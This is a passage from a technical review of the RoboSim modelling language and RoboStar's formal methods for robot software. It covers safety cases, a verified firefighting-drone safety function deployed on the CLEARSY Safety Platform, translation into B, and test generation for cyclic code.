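Annotations can cause a further mismatch. An engineer might give a hinge one axis in the physical model and another in the annotation that RoboTool uses for the SDF file. The proof and the simulation would then concern two different robots. RoboTool allows this because engineers may want to explore variations in simulation. Miyazawa and colleagues leave an automatic comparison of the values to future work.

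They reply to the larger problem that the equations document how the robot should behave. An engineer using SDF alone has nothing to compare the engine's behaviour with, whereas one with a physical model could check whether a simulated motor produces roughly the torque that the equations predict. This is a real improvement, but only if someone makes the comparison.

A more thorough solution would be a physics engine whose equations engineers can inspect, and the 2025 paper mentions ongoing work on generating simulations for one. RoboStar spent an afternoon of its 2026 summer school on physical models, so the research is still active. But the news and recent publications on RoboStar's home page in November 2026 did not mention such an engine.

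## What can a verified model contribute to a safety case?

Simulation runs alone would not show that a robot is safe to use, even if the simulator's physics matched the physical model exactly. Engineers argue for a robot's safety in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, and other kinds argue for properties besides safety. Standards such as ISO 26262, for road vehicles, commonly require assurance cases.

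The argument starts from a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, give an example that begins with "Control System is acceptably safe to operate". The claims below it are that engineers have dealt with every identified hazard and that they developed the software with enough rigour. The argument also includes assumptions, such as that the engineers have identified all the hazards. A proof about a RoboSim model would belong near the bottom, as evidence for one narrow claim.

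### What Cavalcanti says about evidence

Ribeiro and colleagues, including Cavalcanti, argue that the usual code-first approach, with its ad hoc tests, "does not lend itself to provision of evidence" that the result can be trusted. They want engineers to start from models and be able to trace proofs, simulations and deployed code back to them.

Cavalcanti and colleagues explain how these kinds of evidence can support one another. A simulation can quickly show that a property is false, which saves the effort of trying to prove it. If the simulation suggests that the property holds, a proof can confirm it. If the real robot fails a test that the simulation passed, engineers learn something about both the robot and the simulation, provided they know that the two tests correspond.

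Deployment can break the connection between a verified model and the robot's code, because developers who reuse simulation code on the robot have to adapt it to a different programming interface. In the Scientific Computing World interview, Cavalcanti proposes getting the code for both the simulation and the robot from the same models. This isn't always practical. In a case study of a small Segway robot, RoboStar wrote the simulation code without reusing the robot's own code, because the CoppeliaSim simulator does not support that robot.

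Cavalcanti does not say that a safety case may use only verified simulations. In the interview, she says that developers must "provide the evidence that we can rely on that code", but she is talking about robot software in general. In the talk abstract, she presents simulation code that is "guaranteed to be correct" as a benefit of RoboStar, not as a condition for using simulations as evidence. In the joint overview, simulation runs count as evidence on their own, and proofs add further evidence.

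The stricter rule is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. Anyone who cites a simulation run as evidence about a design assumes that the simulation follows the design, and a safety case should justify its assumptions. The soundness check can justify this assumption. Code review and testing could also give it some support, so formal verification is not the only option.

In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, who work outside York, make the more modest argument that testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. They thank Cavalcanti for early comments, but their survey does not assess RoboSim.

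### The firefighting drone

The tutorial by Ribeiro and colleagues shows what evidence from a RoboSim model might look like. Their drone patrols a building along preset GPS coordinates, finds fires with thermal and depth cameras, and sprays them. A separate safety computer runs a safety function, which is software used only to reduce risk. This function signals to the flight software whether the mission may continue.

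The team derived this function from a hazard analysis. For each hazard, they identified what could do harm (such as spinning propellers), what could trigger it, and who or what it could hurt. They then worked out how the drone should respond.

| Hazard | Possible trigger | Required response | In the safety function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost radio link | Interference, or flying out of range | Return or land after a time limit | Yes |
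| Flat battery | The battery runs down | Return or land while enough charge remains | Yes |
| Entry into a forbidden area | Navigation error or loss of control | Turn back at the boundary | No |

The example also assumes that the route is free of obstacles, so it leaves out collision avoidance. The team forbids operators from launching the drone from a moving base, because the drone could not find its way back. A full safety case would have to address all of this elsewhere.

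The RoboSim model of the safety function has three inputs. MissionStart signals the start of the mission, HighBattery is true if the battery's voltage is above a threshold, and CommsLink supplies one bit of the radio signal. The only output, Proceed, is false when the drone must return to base.

During the mission, the software compares the incoming bits with an expected pattern. Each complete pattern resets a clock and sets Proceed to "true". If the bits stop matching, Proceed becomes "false" once the clock passes a time limit, but it can become "true" again if the link recovers. After a low battery reading, Proceed stays "false" until someone recharges and restarts the drone. The team also made "false" correspond to no power, so the drone should return if the safety computer fails.

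Ribeiro and colleagues checked five properties with FDR, and the model passed all of them. Three are general: the software never deadlocks, never livelocks, and is deterministic. The other two are specific to the drone:

- **Battery:** Proceed is "false" from the first low reading onwards.
- **Radio link:** Proceed is "true" when a pattern is complete. After a wrong bit, it is "true" within the time limit and "false" beyond it. (This check assumes that the battery is always high.)

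Both drone-specific checks assume, as mentioned earlier, that every input supplies a value in every cycle, and the battery result depends heavily on this. As the tutorial describes the model, the software checks the battery reading only if a radio bit has arrived in the same cycle. Otherwise it checks only the time limit, so a drone with a low battery could receive "true" and carry on, at least until the time limit or the next bit.

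The assumption is reasonable for the team's circuit board, whose digital inputs always read as on or off. A lost radio signal would presumably appear as a run of identical bits, which can't match the alternating pattern in the check. But engineers could not reuse the battery result for a computer that receives separate radio messages, some of which may never arrive.

### From the model to a circuit board

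The board is the CLEARSY Safety Platform, made by the French company CLEARSY, whose engineers helped write the tutorial. Like a RoboSim model, it repeatedly reads inputs, computes and sets outputs. Developers program it in B, a language that lets them prove a program meets its specification. Railway engineers have used B for decades, for example to develop the control system of the METEOR metro.

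In the tutorial, only parts of the route from RoboSim to the board are automatic.

| Step | Status in the 2025 tutorial |
|---|---|
| Analyse hazards and draw the RoboSim model | Manual |
| Translate the model into tock-CSP and run FDR | Automatic, once engineers have stated the properties |
| Translate the RoboSim model into B | Manual, with a tool under development |
| Check the B program against the RoboSim model | Tool under development |
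| Turn the B program into code for the board | Automatic |

In the last step, two different toolchains turn the same B program into two binaries, and each of the board's two microcontrollers runs both. The board compares the variables of these four copies and switches off all its outputs if they differ, which makes the drone return to base. The comparison can catch a hardware fault or a compiler error, but not a mistake in the B program, because all four copies contain it.

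Proofs about the B program may not catch such a mistake either. In an earlier experiment with the obstacle-avoiding robot, described in *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020), Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues put only "almost minimal" properties in the B specification because they expected engineers to have verified the rest in RoboSim. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise write that engineers who have verified the RoboSim model need not verify the B program, but this is true only if the translation is correct.

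Manual translation is therefore the weakest step in the route. The tutorial's code appears to contain a copying error, because the drone's timing routine uses a constant named after the obstacle-avoiding robot's state machine, although the drone has its own. This error is probably harmless, since a compiler should reject an undeclared constant, but other errors might not be. The translation also assumes that the battery is charged in the first cycle and that the mission cannot start then. The FDR checks start the mission in that cycle, so the program differs slightly from the verified model.

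The team is developing a check to find such differences using forbidden traces, which are sequences of events that the RoboSim model rules out. RoboTool generates the traces, and another model checker, ProB, tests whether the B program can perform them. This should catch many mistakes, but it does not prove that the translator is always correct. RoboStar faced the same problem in *From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers* (2017), which presented a generator that turned RoboChart designs into C++ and left its verification to future work.

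A safety case would also need separate evidence about timing. Ribeiro and colleagues state that the board preserves the model's cycles only if all the work scheduled for a cycle finishes within it. To show this, engineers need a worst-case execution-time analysis, which puts an upper limit on how long the code can take. The tutorial does not include one. The analysis is needed even though the work probably fits easily within a cycle, since the board can run its basic loop tens of thousands of times per second and one time unit in the 2020 experiment lasted 100 ms.

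### Certifying the board and certifying the drone

Certification bodies have approved three complete systems that include the CLEARSY platform at safety integrity levels 3 and 4, the two highest levels on a scale of how much a safety function reduces risk. Approval of the platform makes it easier to certify a product that contains it, but only if the product meets certain conditions. One condition, according to Lecomte and colleagues, is that developers have fully proved the B program.

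The certificates don't cover the drone. The platform's safety case focuses on one danger, an output being on when it should be off. It cannot show that the battery threshold leaves enough charge for the flight home, or that the flight software responds correctly when Proceed becomes "false". The platform's certification also follows railway standards, but the tutorial lists separate standards for aircraft software and drone operations. Cavalcanti makes the general point in the Scientific Computing World interview, calling safety "a system-level property".

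The boards in the tutorial are also not ready for a real drone. CLEARSY sells them for research and development, and they lack some protections, such as electrical isolation between the two halves of the board. According to CLEARSY's seminar slides, *From RoboSim to another CSP* (2022), users of the industrial version must develop their own motherboard for the inputs and outputs, with "more risks to make mistakes".

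### Testing cyclic code

Engineers can also look for translation errors by testing the finished code. RoboTool can generate tests from a RoboChart design. It makes a small change to the design, such as removing a transition, and uses a model checker to find a sequence that ends with an event the original design forbids. One such sequence for the obstacle-avoiding robot is:

move(lv, 0), tock, obstacle, move(lv, 0)

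Here the robot sets off, one time unit passes, the robot meets an obstacle, and it then gets a command to drive straight on. The test takes the software through the first three events and checks whether the fourth follows. If it does, the software fails. If the software cannot get through the first three, the result is inconclusive.

On cyclic code, this test is always inconclusive, as Cavalcanti and Hierons (2023), in *Challenges in testing of cyclic systems*, explain. It begins by waiting for a call to move, but cyclic code writes no outputs until it has read all its inputs, and the test has not supplied any. Cavalcanti and Hierons propose converting the sequence into reads and writes:

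read obstacle = false, write move(lv, 0), tock, read obstacle = true, write move(lv, 0)

They discard sequences that would make useless tests even after conversion.

| Sequence from the design | Problem on cyclic code |
|---|---|
| Ends with a forbidden input, such as an obstacle | The code reads the register whether or not it uses the value, so a tester cannot see it refuse the input |
| Needs an obstacle after 1 time unit, when the cycle period is 2 | The code does not read its inputs at that time |
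| Calls move twice in one cycle | The code can write each output only once per cycle |

The converted tests leave out a double call to move, the same kind of conflict that the team found in the Alpha algorithm's design, so they can't replace the schedulability check.

Engineers could avoid the conversion by generating tests from a RoboSim model, but Cavalcanti and Hierons prefer to relate failures to the original design. Their method also works without a RoboSim model, so it could provide some evidence about handwritten simulations.

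In 2023, they still had to formalise the conversion and show that it yields enough tests to expose any faulty program. Cavalcanti announced soundness and completeness results in a 2024 conference talk, *Comparing Reactive Models and Cyclic Components of Robotic Systems*. In *Reactive model-based testing of cyclic systems* (2026), Cavalcanti and Hierons worked on automating the conversion and the use of the resulting tests.

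### Keeping the evidence up to date

A proof loses its value in a safety case if the design changes and nobody repeats the proof. Yan and colleagues, including Cavalcanti, automate much of this work for RoboChart. An engineer writes each requirement in structured English. The tool then turns it into a property that a model checker can test, runs the check and adds the result to the assurance case. They tried this on several systems, including a mail delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. The automatic steps took milliseconds, whereas writing one property by hand typically takes several minutes. Engineers still have to write the structured requirements, which requires knowledge of the model.

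The method does not yet cover RoboSim, and Yan and colleagues list simulation as future work. Extending it seems feasible, since FDR can already check RoboSim models. But the present method would not be enough for the drone because, unlike the soundness check, it ignores refusals, so the software could pass a requirement without ever giving the required response.

### Use outside RoboStar

CLEARSY's work on RoboSim is the clearest industrial involvement so far, but it is joint research, and the company described its 2020 translation as an experiment. The UK Atomic Energy Authority is helping to fund a RoboStar doctoral project on robots that handle hazardous substances. The funding shows interest in the research but does not establish that the Authority uses RoboSim.

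*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses RoboChart to model a robot that inspects sites for radiation in the nuclear industry. A "safety wrapper" in the robot's software blocks commands that are too dangerous at the current hazard level. The model is a RoboChart design, so the study doesn't test RoboSim's approach to simulation.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's profile page *Professor Ana Cavalcanti* states that RoboStar's approach can provide "reliable evidence of trustworthiness". The Academy funds Cavalcanti's chair, so this is not an independent assessment. There is no known commercial product that relies on RoboSim, and no known independent evaluation or detailed outside criticism of it. The lack of criticism is weak evidence in RoboSim's favour, since it may only mean that few people outside the team and its partners have tried the language.
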